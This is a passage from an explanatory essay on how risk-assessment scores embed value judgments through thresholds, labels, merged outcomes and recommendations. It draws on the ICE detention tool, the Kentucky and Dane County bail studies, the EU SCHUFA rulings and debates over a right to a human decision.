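The case for reporting only a probability is strongest when the alternative is a recommendation. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide which immigrants to detain. According to the 2018 complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, officers ask each new detainee dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, and the program then recommends what to do. The Intercept (2020) lists the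 program's four original outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of release on bond, outright release, and referral to a supervisor.

In 2017 ICE removed its risk assessment tool's option of recommending release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed the change. The department said it brought the tool into line with an executive order in which President Trump called for an end to "catch and release". Accounts differ on whether the tool could still recommend bond. The Intercept, citing data the NYCLU obtained, reports that ICE had already removed that option in 2015. But in a statement that Vice quotes, ICE said after the 2017 change that the tool could still make recommendations on bond.

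ICE could make this change without new evidence about who would flee or commit crimes. A tool that recommends detention however low the risk has a threshold of zero, which under the errors-only formula gives needless detention no weight. The program could still refer cases to a supervisor, and officers could override it, as the NYCLU notes. But an officer could no longer infer from a recommendation to detain that this person was riskier than someone the tool would once have released. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* also reports an allegation by the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, that ICE changed the tool to classify long-standing residents as high risks. If so, ICE altered the risk labels as well as the recommendations.

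The Davis Vanguard, a local news site covering the two groups' class action against ICE's New York office, reports that the share of people granted release fell from 47% before June 2017 to 4% over the next two years. The change to the software may not explain the whole fall, because officers had begun to depart from the tool's recommendations four months earlier, in February 2017. In 2020 a federal court ordered the New York office to stop using the altered tool. The two groups later asked the court to enforce the order, saying an ICE official had revealed that the agency was not complying. If the program had shown only probabilities, ICE could still have told its officers to detain everyone, but it could not have presented that policy as the result of assessing each person.

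### Labels and cut-offs

A label such as "high risk" depends on a cut-off that somebody chose, even though the label doesn't recommend an action. Virginia's commission, for example, based its cut-off on the state's goal for freeing prison beds, a goal that nobody could have derived from data on reoffending alone.

Cut-offs can also distribute errors unequally between groups. Let *p* be the share of a group who have a new arrest, PPV the share of people labelled high risk who do, and FNR the share of people with a new arrest whom the label missed. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without a new arrest who nevertheless got the label, is then

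FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) considers scores that mean the same thing in every group, which requires PPV to be equal across groups. Suppose PPV is 60% in two groups, and 60% of the people with a new arrest in each group were labeled high-risk. The false positive rate is then 40% in the group where half the people have a new arrest, and about 13% in the group where a quarter do.

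As Pruss recounts, ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly class Black defendants as high risk than white defendants. COMPAS's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both claims can be true if the groups' rearrest rates differ, and choosing between these two kinds of equality is a value judgment. A tool that reports only probabilities has no false positives until someone uses those probabilities to make decisions. A judge who detains everyone above a certain probability is applying a cut-off, which can produce the same inequality.

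### Two outcomes in one score

Removing the labels and recommendations still leaves a value judgment in the score if the probability combines outcomes that differ in seriousness. *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (Gouldin, 2016) reports that most pretrial tools of the time merged missed hearings and new crimes into a single risk of "pretrial failure". Suppose one defendant has a 28% chance of missing court and a 2% chance of committing an assault, while for another the chances are 10% and 20%. If neither would do both, each has a 30% risk of failure. That figure may be perfectly calibrated, but it gives a missed hearing the same weight as an assault. If an assault is 20 times as bad as a missed hearing, the expected harm from releasing the second defendant is about six times as great.

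A judge who sees only the combined 30% cannot tell how likely the defendant is to miss court and how likely she is to commit a crime, and the two risks call for different responses. Partnership on AI points out that a lack of childcare may cause a defendant to miss court but is less likely to make her commit a crime. Reminders or transport can help people who would otherwise miss a hearing unintentionally. Some jurisdictions also allow detention for only one of the two risks. Gouldin adds that combining them may lead judges to overestimate both.

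The PSA's separate scores avoid this particular problem, though its score for new arrests still covers both minor and serious charges. Every target outcome merges events of different seriousness to some extent, so developers can reduce the merging but can't eliminate it.

The time window is easier to correct for, at least when the form states the period and the judge is careful. If a defendant has a 2.5% risk of a violent rearrest each month, the risk is about 14% over six months and 46% over two years. All three figures are accurate, but a judge considering a month in jail needs the monthly one. Seeing 46% on the form instead could make the defendant seem far more dangerous.

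### Arrests for crime, spending for need

Nobody records every crime, so developers predict arrests or convictions instead. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that, under label bias, giving a model more information can make it worse.

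Suppose Adam and Ben each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for one offence in two where Adam lives and one in five where Ben lives, so Adam has committed about four offences and Ben about ten. Suppose offenders in both neighbourhoods average four offences, and each man's future offending moves halfway from his past total towards that average. Adam will commit four more offences, leading to two arrests, and Ben will commit seven, leading to 1.4 arrests on average. A model that includes the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for Adam, but anyone who reads its score as a forecast of crime will wrongly think he is more dangerous than Ben. A model without the neighbourhood gives both men the same score, which is a worse forecast of arrests but a better forecast of crime.

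Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out a fact improves the forecast of the true outcome if, given everything else in the model, the fact's correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. Nobody can observe the correlation with true offending, so when the researchers used felony arrest records from a large US county, they had to simulate the crimes. If people in one neighbourhood really do offend much more, including the neighbourhood improves the forecast. The developer therefore has to make an assumption about policing that the data can't confirm. As in the situation Douglas describes, a wrong assumption in either direction will harm somebody.

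In medicine, the recorded outcome is often spending. Hospitals use scores to find the patients with the greatest medical need and give them extra care. A seriously ill patient who has trouble getting to a doctor may cost little, so a score can predict her costs accurately and still leave her without the extra care. Researchers can check the results in this case because a dataset from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) includes both spending and health needs. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, research has shown that training models on the true outcome, where possible, reduces racial inequities and improves performance. Better data can solve part of the problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as need.

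### How much of the separation survives

A tool that reports a calibrated probability of one clearly named outcome avoids many of these problems, but calibration doesn't determine which probability a particular person should get. Suppose police rearrest 30% of young first offenders and 10% of older ones, and the two groups are equally large. A tool that uses age gives young defendants a score of 30% and older ones 10%, while a tool that ignores age gives everyone 20%. Both tools are calibrated. If the threshold for detention is 25%, a court using the first tool detains all the young defendants, and a court using the second detains nobody. The first tool predicts rearrest more accurately, but a legislature might reasonably refuse to let courts hold a defendant's age against him, and how much accuracy to give up for that is a value judgment.

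This is still a much narrower value judgment than the one behind a recommendation. Suppose a form gives a defendant a 14% chance of arrest for a violent offence within six months and lists the facts behind that figure. The judge still has to weigh jail against the risk of that offence, and she can allow for the difference between an arrest and a crime. If the form said only "detain", she would have no risk to weigh. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore largely works for the trade-off between the harm of jail and the harm of crime, as long as the score doesn't merge outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. It doesn't work for choosing which event to predict and which facts may count against a person, because the developers make those choices before the judge sees a score.

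## How seeing a score changes the trade-offs people make

Even a form that gives only a calibrated probability may affect how a judge weighs jail against crime. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court and plans to release him. If a score of 60% persuades her that she has underestimated the risk, she may detain him. Or she may still believe 40%, but the score may make her think more about missed hearings and less about his job. If the form also recommends detention, she may fear being blamed if she releases him and he disappears.

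Seeing a score can change a judge's estimate of the risk, which is *p* in the threshold formula. It can also make her pay more attention to risk or fear blame, and either of these lowers the threshold, so she jails a defendant whose risk she would otherwise have accepted. The view that the tool predicts and the person supplies the values allows only for the change in her estimate. Her decision looks the same whichever of these changes caused it, so researchers have had to design studies that hold either the estimate or the score fixed.

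### Weighing risk more heavily

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the weight people put on risk from their estimate of it. They recruited 2,140 laypeople in the United States through an online work platform. About half read profiles of criminal defendants, and the rest read profiles of applicants for government home improvement loans. Some participants also saw a score, in steps of 10%, estimating how likely the defendant was to miss court or be rearrested, or how likely the applicant was to default. The score came without a recommendation.

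Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the others decide whom to detain or refuse, because asking the same people to estimate and then decide would have made all of them think about risk, whether or not they saw a score. They used the average estimate for each profile as the risk that deciders perceived, with separate averages for people who saw the score and people who didn't. They then checked whether deciders who had seen a score responded differently to the same perceived risk than those who hadn't.

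Seeing the score changed the trade-offs people made in both settings. Among defendants with a perceived risk of 30%, the score lowered the detention rate by about 6 percentage points, and among those with a perceived risk of 60%, it raised the rate by about 9. In a simulation of the effect of this change alone, detention fell for both Black and white defendants, but more for white defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

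In the loan decisions, participants put the average applicant's risk of default at 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it. The lower estimates should have led to fewer refusals, but the refusal rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%. Among applicants they judged to have a 30% risk, participants refused 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen estimate that the overall refusal rate would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only participants' risk estimates. Participants did not seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

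Both results have other possible explanations. Suppose every participant detains defendants whose risk they estimate at above 50%. Estimates for one defendant average 60%, but they vary so widely that a third of participants put him below 50% and release him. If a score brings everyone's estimate close to 60%, they all detain him. For a defendant whose estimates average 30%, closer agreement lowers the detention rate because fewer participants put him above 50%. Green and Chen found this pattern for defendants, and it can occur without a change in anyone's threshold. They consider the related idea that the score made people more confident, but reply that participants did not report more confidence and that confidence could not explain the loan results. However, people's estimates can move closer together without anyone feeling more confident, and the defendant and loan results may have different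 causes.

For loans, participants may have compared applicants with each other rather than with a fixed threshold. Someone who refuses the 20% of applicants who seem riskiest will still refuse 20% after learning that everyone's risk is lower than she thought. She has not become more averse to risk, but she also had no probability threshold to apply to a score. Either way, better estimates did not lead to more loans, which is a problem for anyone who expects people to weigh outcomes consistently once a tool provides the forecast.

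The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested 340 real judges, though on hypothetical sentencing cases. Green and Chen report that seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. Perhaps the judges treated poverty as a reason for leniency until the assessment made them think of it as a sign of risk. If so, the score displaced a value judgment like the one Virginia's judges may have made when they gave unemployed offenders shorter sentences. Or the assessment may have convinced the judges that the poor defendant was more dangerous than they had thought. Green and Chen point out that comparing decisions with and without a score cannot show which explanation is right, because the judges' own estimates of the risk are missing.

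### Adding a recommendation in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's law let a researcher study the effect of recommendations while the risk scores stayed the same. Kentucky's judges set bail over the phone, usually within a few minutes, after a court officer describes the case. From March 2011 the officers used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. They could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

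In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analysed about 131,000 of these cases. After recommendations were added, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, while the share among high-risk defendants showed no similar rise. The judges already had the risk levels, so adding a recommendation should have changed nothing if it only conveyed information about risk.

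That is a rise of about half, but the recommendation may not explain all of it, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" rather than "high". Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants just above the line.

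To find out how often judges had ignored the levels, she turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to somewhere between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a rise of 30% to 40% in lenient bail for these borderline defendants. (An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), gives only the 40%.)

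Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it. The results are consistent with this, but the court records contain nothing about what judges feared.

The judges may have changed their decisions for other reasons. Because "moderate" is a label rather than a probability, a judge who learns that the legislature would release moderate-risk defendants may lower her estimate of their risk. This explanation is less convincing for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no points on the risk score. Any judge could tell that they were low-risk, yet their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges may also have accepted that a legislature is entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear,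 and so deferred to its value judgment rather than using it as cover. Or they may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

Whatever the reason, the recommendation changed decisions without any new prediction. Sentencing guidelines can have a similar effect. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which somebody had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Sentences moved in the direction of the mistake, even though it contained no information about the offender.

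Judges in Kentucky kept much of their independence after the law changed. They still required money from about half of the defendants for whom the new law recommended lenient bail.

### When departing from a recommendation is costly

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model how people decide when a recommendation changes how bad an error is for them. A judge has some private information and also sees a recommendation to detain or release. She cares about the same two errors as the public does, but if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, she suffers an additional penalty, Δ. This could be an audit or bad press. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more sharply than gains and may measure losses from the recommended action.

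Without Δ, the judge detains anyone whose risk is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). After a recommendation to detain, a missed offence costs her C_FN + Δ, so her threshold falls to

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ).

After a recommendation to release, the additional cost applies to a needless detention, and her threshold rises to

(C_FP + Δ) / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ).

If a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention, a judge would ordinarily detain defendants whose risk is above 25%. If an error made against the form's recommendation also carries an added harm, Δ, twice as large as the harm of a needless detention, that threshold falls to about 17% when the form recommends detention and rises to 50% when it recommends release. A judge who has read the form and puts a defendant's risk at 30% will therefore jail him if the form recommends detention and release him if it recommends release.

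Following a recommendation more closely in this way wastes what the judge knows. Suppose that half of 100 defendants have a 10% risk and half a 40% risk, and that the judge can tell which is which in court. With a threshold of 25%, she releases the first 50 and detains the others. She then receives a tool that recommends detention for a random half of each group. She knows the tool is worthless, but Δ is eight times the harm of a needless detention, which lowers her threshold to about 8% whenever the tool recommends detention. She therefore also detains 25 people with a 10% risk. This prevents two or three offences but needlessly detains 22 or 23 people, which does more harm than good by her own values. If she had no fear of blame, she would have ignored the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible way of making recommendations is worse than making none.

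The effect is not always harmful. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that without a recommendation the judge's payoffs match the public's, but elected judges may already be too afraid of releasing the wrong person. If the public's threshold is 25% and fear of bad press has lowered a judge's to 10%, a recommendation to release could raise it again. Kentucky's law may have done something like this. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose threshold is right, and we can no longer infer from the judge's decisions what she thinks the trade-off should be.

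The model can also apply to a score that comes without a recommendation, if the reader infers one. A doctor who sees a high risk of some disease may feel she has to order a test, even though nobody has proposed it, because a missed diagnosis would look worse with a high score on record.

### The Dane County trial

The strongest design for studying these effects is a randomised trial, and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every first hearing, but gave the judge a printout of the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go on a signed promise to return to court. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891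 cases from the first year, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same interim data.

When the judge saw no recommendation, the decision matched what the PSA would have recommended about 70% of the time. This figure shows how often judges would have agreed with the tool anyway, not how often they followed it. When the judge had a printout, agreement was about 76%.

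The PSA printout did not change how many defendants got each kind of bail, but it did seem to change who got which. Based on the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report, when the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the judge granted 705 signature bonds with the printout and 705 without it, in groups of almost equal size.

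Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors. They count an error when the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or grants a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but the comparison requires only the difference in errors between cases with a printout and cases without one. Case numbers decided which cases got a printout, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge grants signature bonds to fewer of these people in one group, she must be imposing cash bail on more of them.

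For missed hearings, the counts in Imai and colleagues work out as follows:

| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Signature bond, came to court | 51.6% | 51.1% |

Signature bonds for people who then missed court rose by 0.2 points and needless cash bail rose by about 0.6 points, so total errors rose by 0.8 points. By a rough calculation from the same counts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the PSA could still have made a modest difference for better or worse. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because the recommendations tend to do worse than the judge does alone, and moving towards them is therefore unlikely to make her much more accurate.

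A judge's values can change even if her total number of errors does not. If she needlessly imposed cash bail on ten more people and missed ten fewer offenders, she would make as many errors as before but with a very different trade-off. This apparently did not happen overall in Dane County, where neither kind of error changed much. The trial is therefore evidence against a large general shift towards caution, such as the one Green and Chen saw in the loan decisions. The judge did not adopt the tool's general severity. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while she imposed it in roughly 25%. Imai and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers a new crime very harmful.

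Shifts in opposite directions for different people are harder to rule out. Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at all risk levels and stricter towards men with high scores. In their counts, the share of women who got cash bail fell from 21% to 16%, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. The evidence is weak, and the PSA doesn't use gender. But if the effect is real, an unchanged average would hide a change in how the judge treated each group, and counting errors would not show whether anyone intended it.

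The trial also can't show why agreement rose. The judge received the scores and the recommendation on the same printout, so she may have revised her estimates, thought more about risk or worried about departing from the recommendation. Any of these would bring her decisions closer to the PSA's recommendations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to provide scores alone in some cases and scores with a recommendation in others, and find out what the judge believed about the risk.

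### Scores that count as decisions

How much a score influences a decision also matters in European law, which gives people rights against automated decisions that they don't have against human ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A company that only sells scores could argue that it makes no decisions.

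The German credit agency SCHUFA argued before the EU's Court of Justice, in case C-634/21, that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could fall into a gap in the law, because the agency would claim that it had decided nothing and the bank usually could not explain the score.

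The judgment is based on how people use a score, not on what its maker calls it. It gives no method for measuring whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and the Dane County trial shows why a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to establish this. A loan officer who would have refused the same applicants without seeing their scores agrees with the scores but does not rely on them. Measuring reliance therefore requires knowing what she would have decided without the scores.

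In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what such companies must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her personal data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be sufficient. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. This explanation would help a customer challenge the prediction. She may also want to know why the phone company considered the risk too high for this contract. The answer depends on the company's payoffs rather than on her data.

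## Who should set the trade-off, and at what level

The phone company chose its own payoffs, and the customer may wonder why the company should make that choice. Whether a person must make the value judgment is a separate question from whether someone must make it anew in each case. The committee behind the American statin guideline chose thresholds of 3% and 5% once, for millions of patients. People chose those values, but they weren't the doctors treating each patient. So even if only people can make value judgments, it doesn't follow that every doctor or judge should have discretion.

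The trade-off could come from a legislature or agency that fixes it for everyone, the official in charge of the case, the person affected, or a statistical model that learns it from somebody's choices. Much depends on who bears the harm. A patient considering a statin would suffer both the stroke and the side effects, so she has a strong claim to weigh them herself. A defendant has a weaker claim because, although he would suffer the month in jail, somebody else would suffer the crime. If he could set the threshold, he would presumably pick one that released him, just as a job applicant would pick one that got her an interview. He still knows best how jail would affect him, so a court has good reason to ask him about that, even though it can't let him decide how much the crime matters. In hiring, the employer bears the loss from a bad choice and has the most obvious claim to set the trade-off,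 but a legislature may limit that claim to protect groups that employers have shut out.

### The case for a fixed rule

Suppose one bail judge detains everybody above a 20% risk and another detains everybody above 60%. A man with a 40% risk then goes to jail or goes home depending on who is on duty. People who favour fixed rules consider this unfair to him even if each threshold is defensible, because courts should treat like cases alike. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that this kind of unwanted variation between judgments, which they call noise, does harm even when the judgments are right on average, because undeserved leniency toward one defendant does not offset undeserved severity toward another.

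The threshold formula supports them. Let *t*\* be the right threshold and *t* the one a judge uses. By the errors-only formula, detaining someone with risk *p* is worth (C_FP + C_FN) × (*p* − *t*\*), which is negative if *p* is below *t*\*. The judge gets every case between *t* and *t*\* wrong. If defendants' risks are evenly spread, adding up the losses from these cases gives a total proportional to (*t* − *t*\*)². Averaged over many judges, the loss is therefore proportional to

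(average *t* − *t*\*)² + variance of *t*.

If the right threshold is 25%, and half the judges use 15% and half use 35%, their average threshold is right, but they do as much harm as if they all used 35%. A legislature that fixed the threshold at 30% would make every judge use the wrong threshold, but would do only a quarter as much harm.

A written threshold is also easier to dispute. Voters can read it and defence lawyers can argue that it is too low, whereas a judge's own threshold can be inferred only from a pattern across hundreds of cases. This is true only if the threshold is published, and an agency can build a rule into software without making it public, as ICE did with its detention tool.

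Lawmakers can also set the wrong quantity. Virginia's lawmakers in effect chose what share of nonviolent offenders to divert from prison, rather than a risk threshold. Suppose the lowest-risk quarter of offenders are those with a risk below 15% one year, but those below 10% the next, because the courts see more low-risk people. If the state always diverts a quarter, an offender with a 12% risk avoids prison in the first year but not in the second, although the harms of prison and crime are the same. A state with a limited number of prison beds may have to accept this, but its trade-off then depends on how many beds it has.

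Choosing between a fixed rule and a judge already requires a view about how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Dane County judge's unaided decisions with following the PSA's recommendations in every case. With missed hearings as the target outcome, the judge's decisions were preferable if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. A county that cares that much about needless bail has a reason to keep the judge. It could also write a more lenient matrix, an option the researchers did not test.

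### What discretion can add

The calculation in favour of a fixed rule assumes that one threshold is right for every case. But if a defendant is nursing a baby, jail does more harm than usual, so the right threshold is higher. No legislature can list every such fact in advance. Suppose the right threshold varies from case to case with variance *V*, and officials' errors in finding it have variance *N*. A rule fixed at the average right threshold causes a loss proportional to *V*. Officials who decide case by case, and who are neither too harsh nor too lenient overall, cause a loss proportional to *N*, so discretion does less harm than the rule only if *N* is smaller than *V*.

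Nobody has measured *V* for bail or psychiatric commitment, but the judges in Monahan and Silver's survey named such different commitment thresholds that *N* could be very large. The radiologists in Chan and colleagues' study had similar thresholds, so letting them set their own adds little noise. It may also add little benefit, if patients with suspected pneumonia need similar thresholds.

Peng and Simard-Halm (2020), in *The Perils of Objectivity*, defend judicial discretion on the grounds that the aims of punishment conflict. Britain's Criminal Justice Act of 2003 recognises several of these aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, but neglects how they compete. Peng and Simard-Halm conclude that a fair sentence requires a judge who learns as much as possible about the offender and has a dialogue with him. They accept that some of the biases behind judges' discretion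 are bigoted, but think removing human input leaves too incomplete a picture of the person.

Someone has to rank the aims of punishment because they conflict, but that alone is no reason to leave the ranking to each judge. If each judge does it, a thief's sentence depends partly on which theory of punishment his judge prefers. A legislature can rank the aims, so the better argument for judicial discretion is that someone has to learn about the individual offender, which a legislature cannot do.

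### A right to a human decision

Some people believe that the state owes a person a decision by a human being, however accurate an algorithm might be. Article 22 of the GDPR gives this idea some force in European law. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks what could justify a right to have a human decide. He points out that no decision is purely a machine's, since people design the tool, choose its training data and label the examples. A right to some human involvement would therefore give people nothing they don't already have. The right must instead require a human to exercise judgment after the machine has classified the person. Huq compares this difference in timing to the legal distinction between a rule, whose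 content lawmakers fix in advance, and a standard, whose content a judge supplies afterwards.

He then considers four reasons why the timing might matter:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons.
- The state may owe people decisions that are reasoned and individual.
- Machine decisions may have harmful effects on society at large.

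He finds that none of them justifies a general right. He is also sceptical of the common complaint that machines are opaque, because nobody can inspect a judge's mind either. Insisting on human decisions can also make results worse. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who made the decisions instead found far fewer.

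Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he thinks would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) presents his conclusion as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. But statistical calibration makes only the probability accurate. ICE's tool could have estimated every detainee's risk perfectly and still recommended detaining all of them. Someone has to decide how bad each error is before one decision can be called better than another, so a right to better decisions needs a public threshold or an official accountable for setting one.

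In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect that as technology improves, the argument that humans catch machines' mistakes will weaken. They defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality instead, using a principle they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be liable to decisions of the same kind, so that a juror can look at the defendant and think that their roles might have been reversed.

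Role-reversibility describes jurors better than it describes bail judges, few of whom are likely to spend a month in jail because they can't raise bail. It also doesn't clearly favour case-by-case decisions. Legislators who fix a detention threshold are subject to it themselves, so a public rule could meet the requirement too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. On this view, AI judges may not need to be in the same position as the people they judge, even though human judges do.

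Mercy gives a more direct reason for deciding case by case. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. The claim about automation is plausible for a checklist. If a program grants leniency to everyone who meets ten conditions, a person who meets them is entitled to leniency and has not received mercy. The reasoning is less convincing for a program that follows no written conditions. Judges can also grant mercy unequally. In Virginia, they extended leniency to Black offenders somewhat less often than to similar white offenders.

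### Thresholds that follow the patient

In medicine, the threshold can depend on each patient's values instead of the official's. Suppose that software reads a mammogram and estimates an 8% chance of cancer. One woman considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so her threshold is 5% and the clinic should call her back. Another considers it only 9 times as bad, so her threshold is 10% and the clinic should not call her back. If the developer builds a single cut-off into the software, both women will get the same decision, which will be wrong for one of them, and neither will know that anyone made the choice for her.

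The software could instead show the probability and let the patient and her doctor choose the threshold. Or it could use a questionnaire to ask her in advance how much risk she can accept, as financial advisers do with investors, and apply the threshold her answers imply. In both cases, patients with the same image but different values get different recommendations. Treating like cases alike requires this if a patient's values are part of her case.

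The difficulties are mostly practical. A patient can't weigh the harm of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have harmed her) if she has never heard of it. The wording of the questions may influence her answers. She may usually dread false alarms but want extra caution this year because her sister has just fallen ill, so she needs a way to override her profile. Some patients will have no view or prefer not to give one. The clinic needs a default threshold for them, and whoever sets it makes a value judgment on their behalf.

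Deciding who should set the trade-off is harder when other people have a stake. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known disorder. Growth hormone would mean two years of daily injections and a risk of rare side effects, with little or no gain in height. The boy may think even a chance of another two centimetres is worth it, but his doctor and the insurer who would pay may disagree. The boy has the best claim to say what two centimetres are worth to him, but he has no special authority over how the insurer spends other people's premiums. Letting patients set the threshold therefore suits statins and breast screening better than expensive treatments. It suits treatments for infectious disease least, because people around the patient bear part of the risk.

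### Learning the trade-off from past choices

People who can't state a threshold still reveal one when they act. Inverse decision theory works backwards from their decisions to the error costs behind them. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how many decisions this takes. They first show that the four payoffs reduce to a single number, *c*, which is the decision threshold. If a doctor predicts perfectly and treats everyone whose risk is at least *c*, then *c* must lie between the highest risk she has left untreated and the lowest she has treated. To find it to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

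ln(2/δ) / (*p*_c × ε)

decisions, where *p*_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are evenly spread, *p*_c is 1, and 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

Decisions in clear cases don't show how people weigh competing values. Someone who prizes freedom of movement and someone who would do almost anything to stop an epidemic would both let through a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared. They might disagree about a traveller with symptoms and no test result.

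Doctors and judges do not predict perfectly, and people who use the method can mistake prediction errors for values. Suppose a doctor regards a missed case as 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, so she means to treat patients whose risk is above 10%. If she overestimates every risk by a factor of two, she will treat patients whose true risk is above 5%. Someone who assumes that she predicts accurately will infer that she considers a missed case 19 times as bad. A tool that combines accurate predictions with this inferred threshold would recommend treating patients with a 7% risk, whom she would not treat if she knew their risk.

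Laidlaw and Russell show that the true trade-off can sometimes be recovered from a doctor who decides badly. If an emergency doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the researcher knows this, the researcher can calculate each patient's risk from those two facts and find the risk threshold at which she acts. Even a researcher who doesn't know which facts she ignores can sometimes recover the trade-off, with more data and assumptions. In general, though, bad predictions and unusual values can produce the same choices, as Rambachan found for New York's judges. The method also assumes that the researcher knows what the doctor saw, so she can't have private information.

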